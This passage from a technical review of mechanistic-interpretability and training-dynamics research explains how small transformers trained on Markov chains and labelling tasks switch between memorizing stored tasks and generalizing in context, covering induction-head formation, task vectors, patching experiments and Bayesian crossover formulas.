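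The calculation treats the transition counts as independent draws and the averages as normally distributed. Both are approximations, since neighbouring transitions share a state. At a pool size of 64, the estimate fell late in training. Gibson and colleagues think this drop is probably an artifact of the method, and they left that pool out of their plot.

The task vector could identify the chain in two ways. It might be a compressed table of the context's transition frequencies, from which the second MLP block computes which chain produced the context, or it might already represent the posterior, the weights that retrieval assigns to the stored chains. To distinguish these, Gibson and colleagues trained one linear decoder to identify the chain from the task vector and another to reproduce the transition frequencies from it. The first decoder tests for the posterior because it learns to output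 a probability for each chain.

The raw losses of the two decoders aren't comparable, so the researchers built reference vectors by training averaged pair embeddings directly for one objective or the other. On each objective, a score of zero means the transformer's vectors do as well as vectors optimized for that objective, and a score of one means they do only as well as vectors optimized for the other.

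The score for transition frequencies was above one at every network width and pool size tested. The score for chain identity was below one, meaning the decoder beat its comparison, as long as the pool was small enough for the width. The task vector therefore represents the posterior in the networks with small enough pools. With larger pools neither decoder beat its comparison, so what the vector represents there is less certain.

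Clustering, mutual information and decoding measure what the vector contains, while patching tests whether the network uses it. Gibson and colleagues ran a network on a sequence from chain A and stored the output of the second attention block at every position. They then ran it on a sequence from chain B, replacing that block's output with the stored vectors, and repeated the experiment with the chains swapped.

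If the second MLP block takes the chain from the task vector and the current state from elsewhere, then patching the vector from a chain B sequence into a chain A sequence that ends in state 3 should make the network predict row 3 of chain B's matrix. At pool sizes of 64 and 128, the patched network followed a hybrid predictor that does this. The predictor weighs the stored chains by the context of the sequence that supplied the vector and uses the current state of the sequence that received it.

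This swap is the strongest evidence for the circuit because it changes one signal and the output changes exactly as predicted. Replacing the output of the first attention block worked similarly in the unigram retrieval phase. In both kinds of retrieval, the model therefore seems to summarize the context in a vector before looking up a row.

The evidence for the complete list of edges is weaker than the evidence for the role of the vector. The sparse circuit traced at a pool size of 32 did not reproduce the behaviour of networks trained on 64 or 128 chains, and adding more edges helped only gradually. Gibson and colleagues suggest that networks above the first threshold keep the same three-part structure but develop additional dependencies between blocks. This explanation doesn't fit the 64-chain network well, because 64 is below their estimate of that threshold, though the threshold varies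 between seeds.

### Looking for stored rows in the neurons

Retrieval also requires the transition matrices to be stored somewhere in the weights. In the circuit, the lookup happens in the second MLP block, where Park and colleagues had already searched for the matrices.

That block has 256 hidden neurons. Each neuron writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Park and colleagues passed each vector through the network's final normalization, linear map and softmax, which gives a distribution over next states for every neuron without running any sequences. For each of 100 randomly chosen rows of the training matrices, they picked the neuron whose distribution was closest to that row. They did the same for rows from unseen chains.

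| Pool size | Rows in the pool | Average KL, seen chains | Average KL, unseen chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 640 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 2,048 | 20,480 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

In an untrained network the average was 0.34. Against this baseline, all the trained networks appear to have memorized something, even the one with 2,048 chains, which follows bigram inference. Unseen chains are a better comparison, because the closest of 256 varied distributions will resemble almost any row to some extent. By that standard, the network with four chains has clearly stored its rows, but the advantage for seen chains falls to 0.02 nats at 64 chains and 0.01 at 2,048.

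By the end of training, the network at 64 follows bigram retrieval, so it must store a good deal of the pool despite the small gap. But its 256 neurons are too few for each of the 640 rows to have its own, and a search for single matching neurons will miss a row that the network builds from several. Park and colleagues found signs of such sharing. With small pools, a few neurons were highly active at a time. With large pools, activity spread over many neurons, and approximating the correct row required adding up the outputs of more of them, weighted by their activations.

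They interpret this to mean that larger pools lead to more distributed storage. That is plausible for 64 chains but harder to accept for 2,048, where the second MLP block mainly converts counted frequencies into a prediction and would need many active neurons even if it stored no chains.

The timing of memorization supports the link to retrieval more clearly. With four chains, the neurons came to match seen rows better than unseen rows as the network entered the bigram retrieval phase. With 64 chains, this separation was only partial. With 2,048, the neurons resembled training rows less than random rows.

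### Attention maps at successive steps

Park and colleagues also plotted which positions attend to which in their single-head run with 64 chains, where there is no question of which head to examine.

| Training step | Dominant predictor | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | uniform | uniform |
| 189 | unigram inference | most of the context | mostly uniform |
| 855 | bigram inference | almost only the preceding state | successors of the current state |
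| 110,133 | bigram retrieval | the preceding state and partly the current one | mostly uniform |

At step 855, the second layer's attention peaks where an induction head should look, at positions whose predecessor equals the current state. By step 110,133 these peaks are gone, and the layer's only head averages the whole context. The circuit for bigram inference therefore doesn't survive intact in this network, even unused, once retrieval takes over. A network with more heads could in principle keep both attention patterns.

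The maps for other pool sizes fit the same account. With four chains, attention to the preceding state appears only in the bigram retrieval phase, and with 2,048 chains, the induction pattern appears with bigram inference. At the boundaries between phases, Park and colleagues averaged the attention maps of the two neighbouring phases, and the average correlated strongly with the actual map. This is consistent with their view of the model as a mixture of predictors, but any gradual change from one attention pattern to another would produce similar intermediate maps.

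Park and colleagues call their mechanistic analysis preliminary. The attention maps show where the network attends but don't establish that its prediction depends on that attention, and Park and colleagues note that patching attention could help settle this. Gibson and colleagues later cut edges in the network, which supplied much of the missing causal evidence, though for networks trained with somewhat different settings.

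### Deeper networks

The two-layer network has few places to put each step. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found the induction mechanism spread over more layers in a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 each attend to the preceding symbol, so together they let each position carry the identity of the two symbols before it. The head in layer 5 then attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the latest pair (for example, "nh" if the input ends in "nh"). This finding rests on attention maps, so it has the same limitation as Park and colleagues' maps.

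Yan and colleagues studied retrieval in six-layer transformers trained on Markov chains with six states. They defined a task vector differently, as the average hidden state over long sequences from one chain minus the average over all chains. With three training chains, hidden states in most layers were close to a weighted mixture of the three task vectors plus a term for the current state, and the weights closely tracked the exact Bayesian posterior. Moving a hidden state to a randomly chosen mixture reduced the KL divergence between the output and the prediction implied by that mixture from 0.23 to 0.06. Assigning the vectors to the wrong chains left the divergence at 0.14 to 0.20, so the effect depends on the individual vectors and not just on the plane they span.

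A sum of a chain term and a state term no longer described the structured variation well towards the end of the network. The share that depended jointly on chain and state was below 2% in the first three layers and 51% in the last. A decoder should produce this pattern, because the correct row depends on the combination of chain and current state.

Their more surprising result concerns networks that retrieve and infer at the same time. Three major chains supplied 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of minor chains supplied the rest. Yan and colleagues removed parts of the hidden state in layers 2 to 4 and measured the percentage of the benefit of context that disappeared.

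| Removed part of the hidden state | Benefit lost on major chains | Benefit lost on unseen chains |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace of the major chains' task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Nearly perpendicular subspace, found by optimization | 2% | 99.6% |

Removing the task vectors made predictions on the major chains worse than having no context at all, but mostly spared the unseen chains. Removing the other subspace had the opposite effect. Yan and colleagues found that subspace by optimizing on sequences from the minor chains, so some damage to other unfamiliar chains was expected. The small effect on the major chains is more informative, as is the finding that removing the same number of random directions worsened predictions by only about 3%. The deeper network thus kept both strategies available, while the single-head network with 64 chains apparently did not. The experiment locates the information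 used for unseen chains but does not identify the attention pattern or MLP computation that produces it, and Yan and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of how the network handles those chains.

There is less evidence from language models. Yan and colleagues examined 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as translating a word or giving its antonym. As examples accumulated, hidden states in the middle layers moved towards the task vector of the right task, and only Gemma-3-4B departed from the general pattern across layers. The study was observational, and causal tests in pretrained models remain to be done. Gibson and colleagues point out that earlier research had found task vectors in language models but no circuit that builds and decodes them. They suggest that early layers might collect evidence from the context and later layers decode it, but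 they traced only the two-layer network.

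## Locating the first threshold: a race between circuits

The same two-layer network can form either a task recognition head or a statistical induction head, so its design does not explain why small pools lead to the first and larger pools to the second. Gibson and colleagues explain this first threshold by timing. An induction head takes about the same number of training steps to form whatever the pool size, while memorization takes longer when there are more chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network starts retrieving stored chains before an induction head can form, and too little error remains to drive the head's growth. With more chains than that, the induction head forms first.

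### Measuring the threshold

Gibson and colleagues locate the threshold with one of the attention measures behind their phase map. It is the weight that the second layer gives to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state, averaged over positions and sequences. A complete induction head scores close to 1, while a layer that attends uniformly scores about 0.1, because roughly one position in ten follows an occurrence of the current state.

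The highest score that a network reaches during training rises steeply with pool size. The cutoff was set at 0.45, about the middle of the rise. By a hand calculation for a context of 256 states, a score of 0.45 means that each matching position gets about seven times the weight of each nonmatching position.

A binary search over pool sizes, run for one random seed, put the threshold at about 94 chains. Each network trained for 10,000 steps, and the next pool was smaller or larger depending on whether the network's attention score had ever passed 0.45. The lowest loss that each network reached on unseen chains also dropped sharply at the threshold, so the attention score does track generalization. The 10,000-step limit could miss a head that forms late, but such heads were rare in the 64 longer runs at K = 94, so a longer limit would probably change the estimate little.

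### How an induction head gets started

To explain the formation time, Gibson and colleagues studied an unlimited pool, where memorization is impossible, and simplified the transformer until they could calculate its training dynamics. They replaced the learned embeddings with vectors that have a one for the current state and zeros elsewhere, kept the output of each attention layer in its own separate space, removed the first MLP block, and replaced the second with a weighted average of four simple predictions. The distribution of random chains is symmetric across the ten states, so each table of matching scores between states reduces to a single number. The simplified model has eight free parameters, not counting the learned biases for relative position.

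This reduced transformer behaves like the full one. Its loss stays for a long time at the level of unigram inference and then drops abruptly to that of bigram inference. Only two attention parameters change much along the way. The first, δ, is the extra score that the first layer gives to the preceding state. At position i, the preceding state then gets a share of the attention equal to

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{i + e^{\delta} - 1}.$$

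The second parameter, β, measures how strongly the second layer matches the current state against what the first layer stored at each position. When both parameters are zero, each layer averages the whole context and the network performs unigram inference. When both are large, the network has a complete induction head.

Matching is useful only if the first layer has stored the preceding states, and storing them is useful only if the second layer matches against them, so it is not obvious why training should increase either parameter. A rough calculation that replaces sums over the sequence with their expected values confirms this mutual dependence, because β and δ then affect the loss only through their product βδ. This product is also positive when both parameters are negative, so the calculation doesn't explain why networks reliably move towards the induction head.

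A more careful calculation finds two small terms that the rough one misses:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{unigram}} - c_\delta\,\delta - c_\beta\,\beta, \qquad c_\delta \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}, \qquad c_\beta \approx \frac{H_N\, I}{3N}.$$

Here N is the sequence length and $H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N$, which is about ln N + 0.58. The factor of one third appears because, at this stage, three of the four simple predictions amount to unigram inference and share the weight equally. The fourth predicts a repeat of the current state, and training quickly discards it.

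$F_1$ measures how often a chain returns to the state it was in two steps earlier, compared with chance. For ten states it equals 9/110, or about 0.08. The excess comes from states that tend to repeat. On average, a state repeats with probability 0.1 and repeats twice in a row with probability 0.018, rather than 0.01, because some states are much more likely to repeat than others. A network that predicts from the average of the context therefore improves slightly if it gives the preceding state extra weight, and this pushes δ up. This is the main early push towards the induction head's first step, although the finished head doesn't use this prediction.

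The quantity I measures a similar advantage for matching. Suppose the current state is A and B often follows A. Before δ has grown, the first layer stores at each position the average of all states so far. Where the sequence has B, this average contains slightly more A than elsewhere, because an A probably came just before. Giving more attention to positions whose averages contain more A therefore moves the prediction towards B, which is correct. The excess at position i is only about 1/i, but it sums to $H_N$ over the sequence. Gibson and colleagues prove that I is never negative, whatever the transition matrix.

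By a rough hand estimate, $I$ is also about 0.08 for ten-state chains. β should therefore grow about $H_N$ times as fast as δ, or 7.5 times as fast with 1,024 states. The reduced transformer is trained with a learning rate of 1, so β would gain about 0.0002 per step and reach 1 after around 5,000 steps.

β and δ grow slowly and steadily, but their effect on the loss is not slow and steady, because attention weights depend exponentially on both parameters. At position 500, the preceding state gets 0.2% of the first layer's attention when δ is 0, 4% when it is 3, and 69% when it is 7. Each parameter also becomes more useful as the other grows. The loss surface is therefore almost flat near the starting point, sloping slightly down towards positive β and δ, and drops steeply where both are around one.

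Because β grows faster, it sets the time until the drop. This time should grow as N/ln N for a network that predicts only the state after the full sequence. A network trained to predict every next state also learns from short contexts, where the gradient on β is larger, and averaging over all context lengths gives $2N/(\ln N)^2$. Going from 256 to 1,024 states should therefore multiply the time by about 3.2 for the first network and 2.6 for the second.

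Pool size does not appear in either formula because the theory assumes an unlimited pool. In a finite pool, $F_1$ and I would be averages over K chains. With a hundred random chains, these averages should be fairly close to their limits. This is probably why the full network's formation time hardly depends on K above the threshold.

### Testing the theory of formation time

Gibson and colleagues tested the theory by removing one of the two biases. After generating each sequence, they resampled its second-to-last state, which breaks the link between that state and the one the network must predict but preserves the longer-range statistics. Without the bias that drives it directly, δ should grow only through its coupling to β, in proportion to the square of training time, while β should still grow in proportion to time. The reduced transformer's parameters followed both predictions. In the unmodified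 task, both parameters grew in proportion to time, also as predicted.

The N/ln N law held in the reduced transformer and in a two-layer transformer without the first MLP block, trained by gradient descent with momentum to predict only the final state. Further experiments restored more of the standard design, including learned embeddings and an MLP that produces the prediction, and varied the optimizer and the position encoding.

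| Position encoding | Optimizer | Predicting only the final state | Predicting every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned bias for each distance | gradient descent | follows N/ln N | follows N/(ln N)² |
| learned bias for each distance | AdamW | still depends on N | nearly constant |
| rotary | AdamW | theory fails | theory fails |

AdamW divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If sequence length only rescales the gradients, this division cancels the effect of length, which would explain the nearly constant time. When the model predicts only the final state, some dependence on N remains, which Gibson and colleagues attribute to noise from small batches. Rotary encoding rotates the same vectors that carry the states by amounts that depend on position, and the theory does not cover how that affects training. Large initial weights make β grow much faster, and with very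 small ones neither parameter follows the simple growth laws.

The network with the threshold of 94 uses AdamW and rotary encoding and predicts every state, so the formulas can't give the number of steps its induction head needs. The theory does explain why a head can form reliably from a nearly flat loss surface, and why it forms abruptly.

### How long memorization takes

A larger pool slows memorization partly because the network sees each chain less often. With 128 sequences per batch, each chain in a pool of 8 supplies 16 sequences per step on average. In a pool of 94 it supplies 1.4, and in a pool of 1,024 it appears about once every eight steps. The network must also store more transition matrices and distinguish more chains with similar state frequencies.

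*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) measured this slowdown in a simpler task. The pool contained K random vectors, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. Each sequence showed 100 labeled vectors, then repeated one of them without its label, and the network had to predict the missing label. It could copy the label from the context or recall it from training. The network had one attention layer, which can find the matching vector, followed by an MLP, which can store the labels. It memorized the labels when the pool had well below 10,000 vectors and learned to copy them from the context when the pool was well above that size.

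They analyzed a model in which attention and the MLP work independently and add their outputs. Early in training, the attention part learns at a rate proportional to $c_1/N$, where $N$ is the number of labelled vectors in the context and $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP still gives to the wrong label. This probability starts at about one half and falls as the MLP memorizes. Memorization slows the copying circuit only by removing the error it learns from. If $c_1$ falls to zero too soon, the copying circuit never forms.

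The copying circuit therefore forms only if

$$t_{\text{copy}} < 2\int_0^\infty c_1(t)\, dt.$$

The left side is the time the copying circuit would need without any memorization. It is proportional to N and does not depend on K. The right side measures how long the MLP takes to memorize the pool. Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory that predicted this time, so they trained the MLP separately on pools of different sizes and found that the time grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$. Setting the two sides equal gives a threshold proportional to $N^{1/0.7}$, or $N^{1.43}$. In the original transformer, without the assumption of independent parts, they measured an exponent of 1.41.

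The integral also shows whether the threshold comes from a race between circuits or from a lack of storage. If the MLP could not store all the labels, $c_1$ would never reach zero, the integral would be infinite, and the copying circuit would always form eventually. The integral was finite for pools between 500 and 50,000 vectors, so the MLP could memorize pools on both sides of the threshold at 10,000. Above the threshold, the network copied because copying was faster to learn.

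The exponent of 1.43 may not apply to Markov chains. In the labelling task, one matching vector in the context is enough for a correct answer, so a longer context only makes the match harder to learn. With Markov chains, a longer sequence also makes bigram inference more accurate, which may be why generalization appeared at smaller pool sizes in the studies with longer sequences. Training networks on Markov chains at several sequence lengths, with all other settings fixed, would show which effect is larger.

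### Why a small early lead decides

In the labelling task, one circuit's success weakens the other's training signal. Gibson and colleagues make a similar argument for Markov chains, where the competing circuits are unigram retrieval and bigram inference. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of two circuits, a and b:

$$\hat p = \vartheta\, \hat p_a + (1-\vartheta)\, \hat p_b.$$

The number ϑ, between zero and one, is the gate. If each $\hat p$ stands for the probability of the state that actually came next, gradient descent changes the gate in the direction

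$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \vartheta} = \frac{\hat p_a - \hat p_b}{\hat p}.$$

The gate moves towards whichever circuit gave the correct state the higher probability. It also scales how fast each circuit learns, because the gradient has a factor of $\vartheta/\hat p$ for the weights of a and $(1-\vartheta)/\hat p$ for the weights of b.

For example, suppose an induction head (a) has barely begun to form and a unigram retrieval circuit (b) is partly trained. They assign probabilities of 0.12 and 0.20 to the correct next state. The gate starts at one half, so the mixture assigns that state a probability of 0.16, and both gradient factors are about 3.1. The gate then shifts towards retrieval. When ϑ has fallen to 0.1, the gradient factor is 0.52 for the induction head and 4.7 for retrieval. The induction head now receives a sixth of its original training signal, although its predictions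 have not become worse.

If the gate learns faster than the circuits, a small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would have predicted better after more training. The induction head's abrupt growth strengthens this effect. Before the jump, the head predicts hardly better than unigram inference, so it can gain little weight against a retrieval circuit that is already improving. After the jump, it predicts well enough to take most of the gate's weight.

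The gate simplifies the competition, since a transformer has no single number that divides its output between two circuits. The argument also assumes that the circuits use different weights, but both traced circuits need the first attention layer, one to average the whole context and the other to pick out the preceding state. One attention head can't do both well, so learning to average first may hold back the induction head more directly than the formula suggests.

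### What the seeds and interventions show

If the two circuits race, networks near the threshold should split into two groups. At K = 94 the circuits take about equally long to form, so random differences in the starting weights or the training batches decide which one leads, and the feedback enlarges that lead. The 64 runs at this pool size split this way. Nguyen and Reddy found the same split among about 250 networks near their threshold. In their theory, the copying circuit's formation time depends exponentially on how strongly its attention matches vectors at the start of training, so small differences between seeds lead to large differences in timing.

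Nguyen and Reddy also showed that a weak initial bias can matter a lot. When labels are random, one label is usually slightly more common in the context and slightly more likely to be the right answer, which pushes the attention layer towards the copying solution. When they removed this bias by giving every context equal numbers of both labels, many more networks failed to learn to copy, and the threshold rose greatly. The two biases found by Gibson and colleagues play a similar role for the induction head, although their resampling experiment removed only one of them.

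To test the race directly, Gibson and colleagues slowed one circuit and, in a separate experiment, sped up the other. They slowed the induction head by cutting the gradient through the first layer's attention to the preceding state to one tenth of its value. This changed the speed of learning but not the network's predictions for any given weights, and the threshold roughly doubled.

To speed up memorization, one experiment gave the network a learned vector for each chain and added the correct one to the input of the second MLP block. The network no longer had to infer the chain from the context. The threshold rose about tenfold, which would put it near 900 chains.

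Both results are in the direction a race predicts, but slowing the induction head is the cleaner experiment. Supplying the chain's identity also lowers the loss memorization can reach, because the network no longer makes errors while working out which chain it is seeing. It also adds 64 weights per chain, about 60,000 for a pool of 940, to a network that originally had 91,400. Some of the tenfold rise may therefore come from better predictions or extra storage instead of faster learning.

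In the labelling task, memorization time grew as $K^{0.7}$. If the same were true for Markov chains, a doubled threshold would mean that the induction head took about 1.6 times as long to form, and a tenfold rise would mean that memorization had become about five times faster. The exponent comes from a different task and network, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

### Could the lower loss decide instead?

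Another explanation leaves out training time and depends only on which solution has the lowest loss. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, found a threshold of this kind for linear regression. Each of their k training tasks is a hidden vector with d components, and the model is a single attention layer without softmax or an MLP. They calculated the weights that minimize the training error plus a penalty on large weights, rather than following the weights through training.

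They found that, in the limit of long contexts and abundant training data, the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks shrinks in proportion to 1 − k/d as the number of tasks k grows, and vanishes once k exceeds d. The likely reason is that when k is below d, the training vectors span only k of the d possible directions, so on average a fraction 1 − k/d of a new vector's squared length lies outside them. Once the training vectors span every direction, a linear rule that works for all of them also works for new ones. This threshold is a property of the best solution, so it doesn't depend on the speed of learning.

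The threshold also depends on what the model can represent. An ideal memorizer that stores all k vectors would keep a large gap until k became exponentially large in d. Linear attention cannot represent that memorizer, so it has to generalize at a much smaller k.

Park and colleagues similarly describe the transitions between their phases as the model finding the algorithm that works best on the training data. For Markov chains, the natural version of this argument compares unigram retrieval with bigram inference, whose ideal losses cross as the pool grows. A rough hand estimate for sequences of 256 states puts the crossing within about a factor of two of 94 chains, so the location of the threshold is compatible with both explanations.

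Other observations fit the race better:

- Networks with somewhat more than 94 chains later return to retrieval and reach a lower training loss. Bigram inference was therefore not the best solution available to them when they adopted it.
- At K = 94, networks trained on the same task distribution end up with different circuits. The ideal losses are practically the same for all of them, so the losses can't determine the outcome.
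- Slowing the gradient for attention to the preceding state leaves the loss of every possible set of weights unchanged. An explanation based only on the lowest loss predicts no change in the threshold, but the threshold doubled.
- With the chain's identity supplied, perfect retrieval has a lower loss than bigram inference at every pool size. Comparing ideal losses would predict no threshold, but one remained at a larger pool size. Limited storage could account for part of this, whereas the race account needs only the time it takes to store more matrices.

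The effect of network width is consistent with a race but is less decisive evidence for one. When Park and colleagues made their network four times wider, the pool size needed for bigram inference rose 16-fold. A wider network should have no trouble implementing bigram inference, so they concluded that retrieval appears relatively faster in bigger models. But a wider network can also store more matrices, so the result could reflect either faster or more accurate memorization.

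The loss still matters in the race, because the gate moves towards the circuit that predicts better at that moment. But early in training both circuits are only partly trained, whereas the ideal losses describe fully trained circuits. A larger pool could therefore favour the induction head in two ways, by slowing retrieval and by making unigram retrieval less accurate even when fully trained. Repeating the slowed-gradient experiment with several slowing factors would show how much the threshold depends on speed alone, because the ideal losses would stay the same.

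## Estimating when, and whether, retrieval returns

A network that forms an induction head first may later lose it. The result of a training run of a given length depends on how long this transient generalization lasts. Researchers still disagree about whether some pool size makes it permanent.

### Transient generalization in image classification

Researchers saw the effect in image classification before they saw it in Markov chains. In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that transformers can lose an in-context skill if some training sequences leave out the information it relies on. Memorizing is the only way to handle those sequences, so it is unsurprising that memorizing takes over. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that the skill can fade even when the context always contains the answer.

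The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence shows eight drawings with their labels, then a ninth that the transformer must label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can find a match and copy its label. Each character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can instead memorize the labels.

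The test for copying used sequences built from two characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random so that memorized labels were useless. A 12-layer transformer's accuracy on this test rose well above chance (50%), peaked and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. Chan's group had stopped training the same configuration at 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

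Depth had no consistent effect on the decline. Adding rotated and flipped drawings to increase the number of training characters from 1,600 to 12,800 raised the peak and slowed the decline, much as a larger pool of Markov chains postpones retrieval. When Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with word embeddings from LLaMa language models, copying again faded wherever it had emerged. Each experiment used only two random seeds, but the decline appeared in so many settings that chance is an unlikely explanation.

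A penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) stopped the decline in copying within the time tested, and the model's recall of memorized labels declined instead. The penalty worked when applied to the MLP blocks or the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. They conclude that copying needs smaller weights than memorizing does, an early hint that the generalizing solution is in some sense simpler.

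### Why the training loss favours memory

Both strategies can reach 100% accuracy in the labelling task, so the advantage of memorizing must be subtle. Singh and colleagues suggested that the advantage comes from imperfect matching. Attention always leaves some weight on drawings that don't match, which makes the copied label slightly less certain, and cross-entropy loss keeps falling as certainty increases.

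Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They changed the training data so that the context contained the same drawing as the query, instead of another drawing of the same character. This made matching easier but left memorizing as hard as before. Copying then persisted to the end of training in a two-layer network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

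For Markov chains, the advantage of memory is much larger, and no such change can remove it, because bigram inference would still have the estimation error calculated earlier even if its matching step were perfect.

### Strategies that share parts

The 2025 study also examined what replaces copying, using a network with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Each sequence showed two labelled drawings of characters and a query. One test swapped the two characters' usual labels. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network's answers shifted from the labels shown in the context, as expected from copying, to the labels from training, as expected from memory.

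The late strategy still needed the context. If the correct label was missing from it, the network scored barely above chance. If the correct label was present but attached to the wrong drawing, the network chose that label 98.7% of the time. It used its memory to choose among the labels in the context, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. Retrieval from a pool of chains similarly combines memory with context, since the network needs the context to identify which chain is running.

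The second attention layer hardly changed during the switch. Its heads attended to a label and copied it to the output under both strategies. In the first layer, each position went from attending to the preceding position to attending to itself. To check this, the researchers gave the final second layer to checkpoints from throughout training. Every checkpoint from after the initial learning phase behaved almost as it had with its own second layer.

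The shared layer explains why copying emerges at all when memorizing wins in the end. A fresh network got stuck on a plateau when trained on data whose labels changed from sequence to sequence, so that only copying could work. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished the ordinary training. A second layer trained only on the memorizing strategy also helped if it was taken between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences into that training. Later versions were probably too specialized to help. Networks that had finished training on the memorizing strategy never developed copying when moved to the ordinary data.

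Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a loss function of four vectors. Copying needs vectors a, b and c, and memorizing needs d, b and c. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the squared errors of the two products. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (E_1 + \mu)\,E_2 + \rho\,\|a \otimes d\|^2 .$$

Either mechanism lowers the first term, but copying alone leaves a remainder proportional to μ. The second term penalizes having a and d at once. In the simulation, d had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, so d took longer to learn. Copying formed first, and then a returned to zero as d grew. When μ was set to zero, copying stayed. That result led to the experiment with identical drawings.

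In Gibson et al.'s Markov-chain networks, by contrast, the first layer keeps its role and the second switches from matching to averaging. Bigram retrieval may therefore form sooner when an induction head is already present, because it can reuse the head's first layer. Transplanting that layer into a fresh network and measuring how soon retrieval appears would test this. The race explanation of the first threshold does not account for this possible help.

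### A formula for the waiting time

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a Bayesian comparison between a memorizing predictor M and a generalizing predictor G. The network's output is an average of the two, weighted by their probabilities given the training data so far. They derive the log-odds of M against G in three steps.

1. Before training, a predictor has a probability proportional to $2^{-\kappa^\beta}$, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. M has a much longer program than G because it includes the table of every stored task.
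2. Each training sequence is evidence. If M has the lower average loss by ΔL, every sequence adds ΔL to the log-odds.
3. A network extracts less from each step as training goes on. They assume that its loss approaches its final value as $t^{-\alpha}$, where t is the number of steps. Adding up these contributions over t steps gives an effective amount of evidence proportional to $t^{1-\alpha}$.

The result is

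$$\eta = \gamma\, t^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L - \Delta\kappa, \qquad \Delta\kappa = \ln 2\,\big(\kappa_M^\beta - \kappa_G^\beta\big),$$

and the weight of the memorizing predictor is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. (They write N for training steps and D for pool size.) Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. The evidence grows without limit while the complexity term stays fixed, so memorizing eventually wins whenever ΔL is positive. Setting η to zero gives the crossover time:

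$$t^* = \left[\frac{\Delta\kappa}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Suppose α is 0.5, so the exponent is 2. With a complexity gap of 10 and γΔL equal to 0.1, the crossover comes at step $100^2$, or 10,000. Doubling the complexity gap to 20 moves it to $200^2$, or 40,000. Halving the loss advantage instead would have the same effect. The crossover step grows faster than linearly with the complexity gap because later steps add less evidence than earlier ones.

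Doubling the pool doubles the size of the stored tables, but the complexity gap does not quite double because of the exponent β. Wurgaft and colleagues found that without β, the formula's complexity penalty is far too strong, which implies that β is below one. If the tables make up most of M's program, doubling the pool multiplies the wait by about $2^{\beta/(1-\alpha)}$, before accounting for any change in ΔL. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the wait is about three times as long.

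### How well the formula fits

The constants α, β and γ are the only free parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted them to the outputs of networks trained on urns, linear regression and classification, using 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and holding out the rest for validation. They fitted the constants separately for each of 72 maps, which differed in MLP width, context length and task dimension. Each map covered 11 training runs.

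| Task | Match with the network's outputs, averaged over maps | Correlation of M's weight with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

This is a strong result for three constants, but the complexity term is the least secure part. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and tables with four standard programs and used the smallest file. In three of the classification maps, this penalized memorizing too heavily at small pool sizes, and they multiplied the size of the generalizing code by five to restore the fit. The size of a compressed file also doesn't measure how hard a computation is for a transformer.

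Predicting when a change will happen is a more demanding test of the formula. For urns with eight kinds of ball, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The crossover time grew faster than linearly with the number of urns, as predicted. But for the two largest pools, the networks moved towards memorizing more slowly than the formula predicts.

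These runs used a learning rate that fell during training. With a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway between the two predictors, which the formula does not allow. Lowering the rate brought them closer to the predicted curve, but not reliably. In regression, it worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

Wurgaft and colleagues did not test the formula on Markov chains, where four predictors compete. They expect the extension to be straightforward, with an added choice between unigram and bigram statistics. The extension would also need a complexity for each of the two unigram predictors.

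### The account from singular learning theory

Carroll and colleagues (2025) reached a similar formula by another route in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which studies Raventós et al.'s regression task. They start from singular learning theory, the branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. In the theory's standard form, the log-odds of M against G after n observations are approximately

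$$n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda \,\ln n .$$

λ is the learning coefficient, a measure of how many parameters a solution effectively uses. In an ordinary statistical model it equals half the number of parameters, and it is smaller where many weight settings are equivalent. Memorizing a pool should need more effective parameters than counting, which would make Δλ positive and favour the generalizing solution until the evidence for memorization outweighs this difference.

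Here the complexity penalty grows only logarithmically with the number of observations n, while the evidence grows in proportion to n. The crossover satisfies $n^*/\ln n^* = \Delta\lambda/\Delta L$. If $\Delta\lambda/\Delta L$ is 10,000, the crossover comes after about 117,000 observations, and if it is 20,000, after about 248,000. Doubling the complexity gap $\Delta\lambda$ therefore slightly more than doubles $n^*$, whereas the formula with α at 0.5 would quadruple it.

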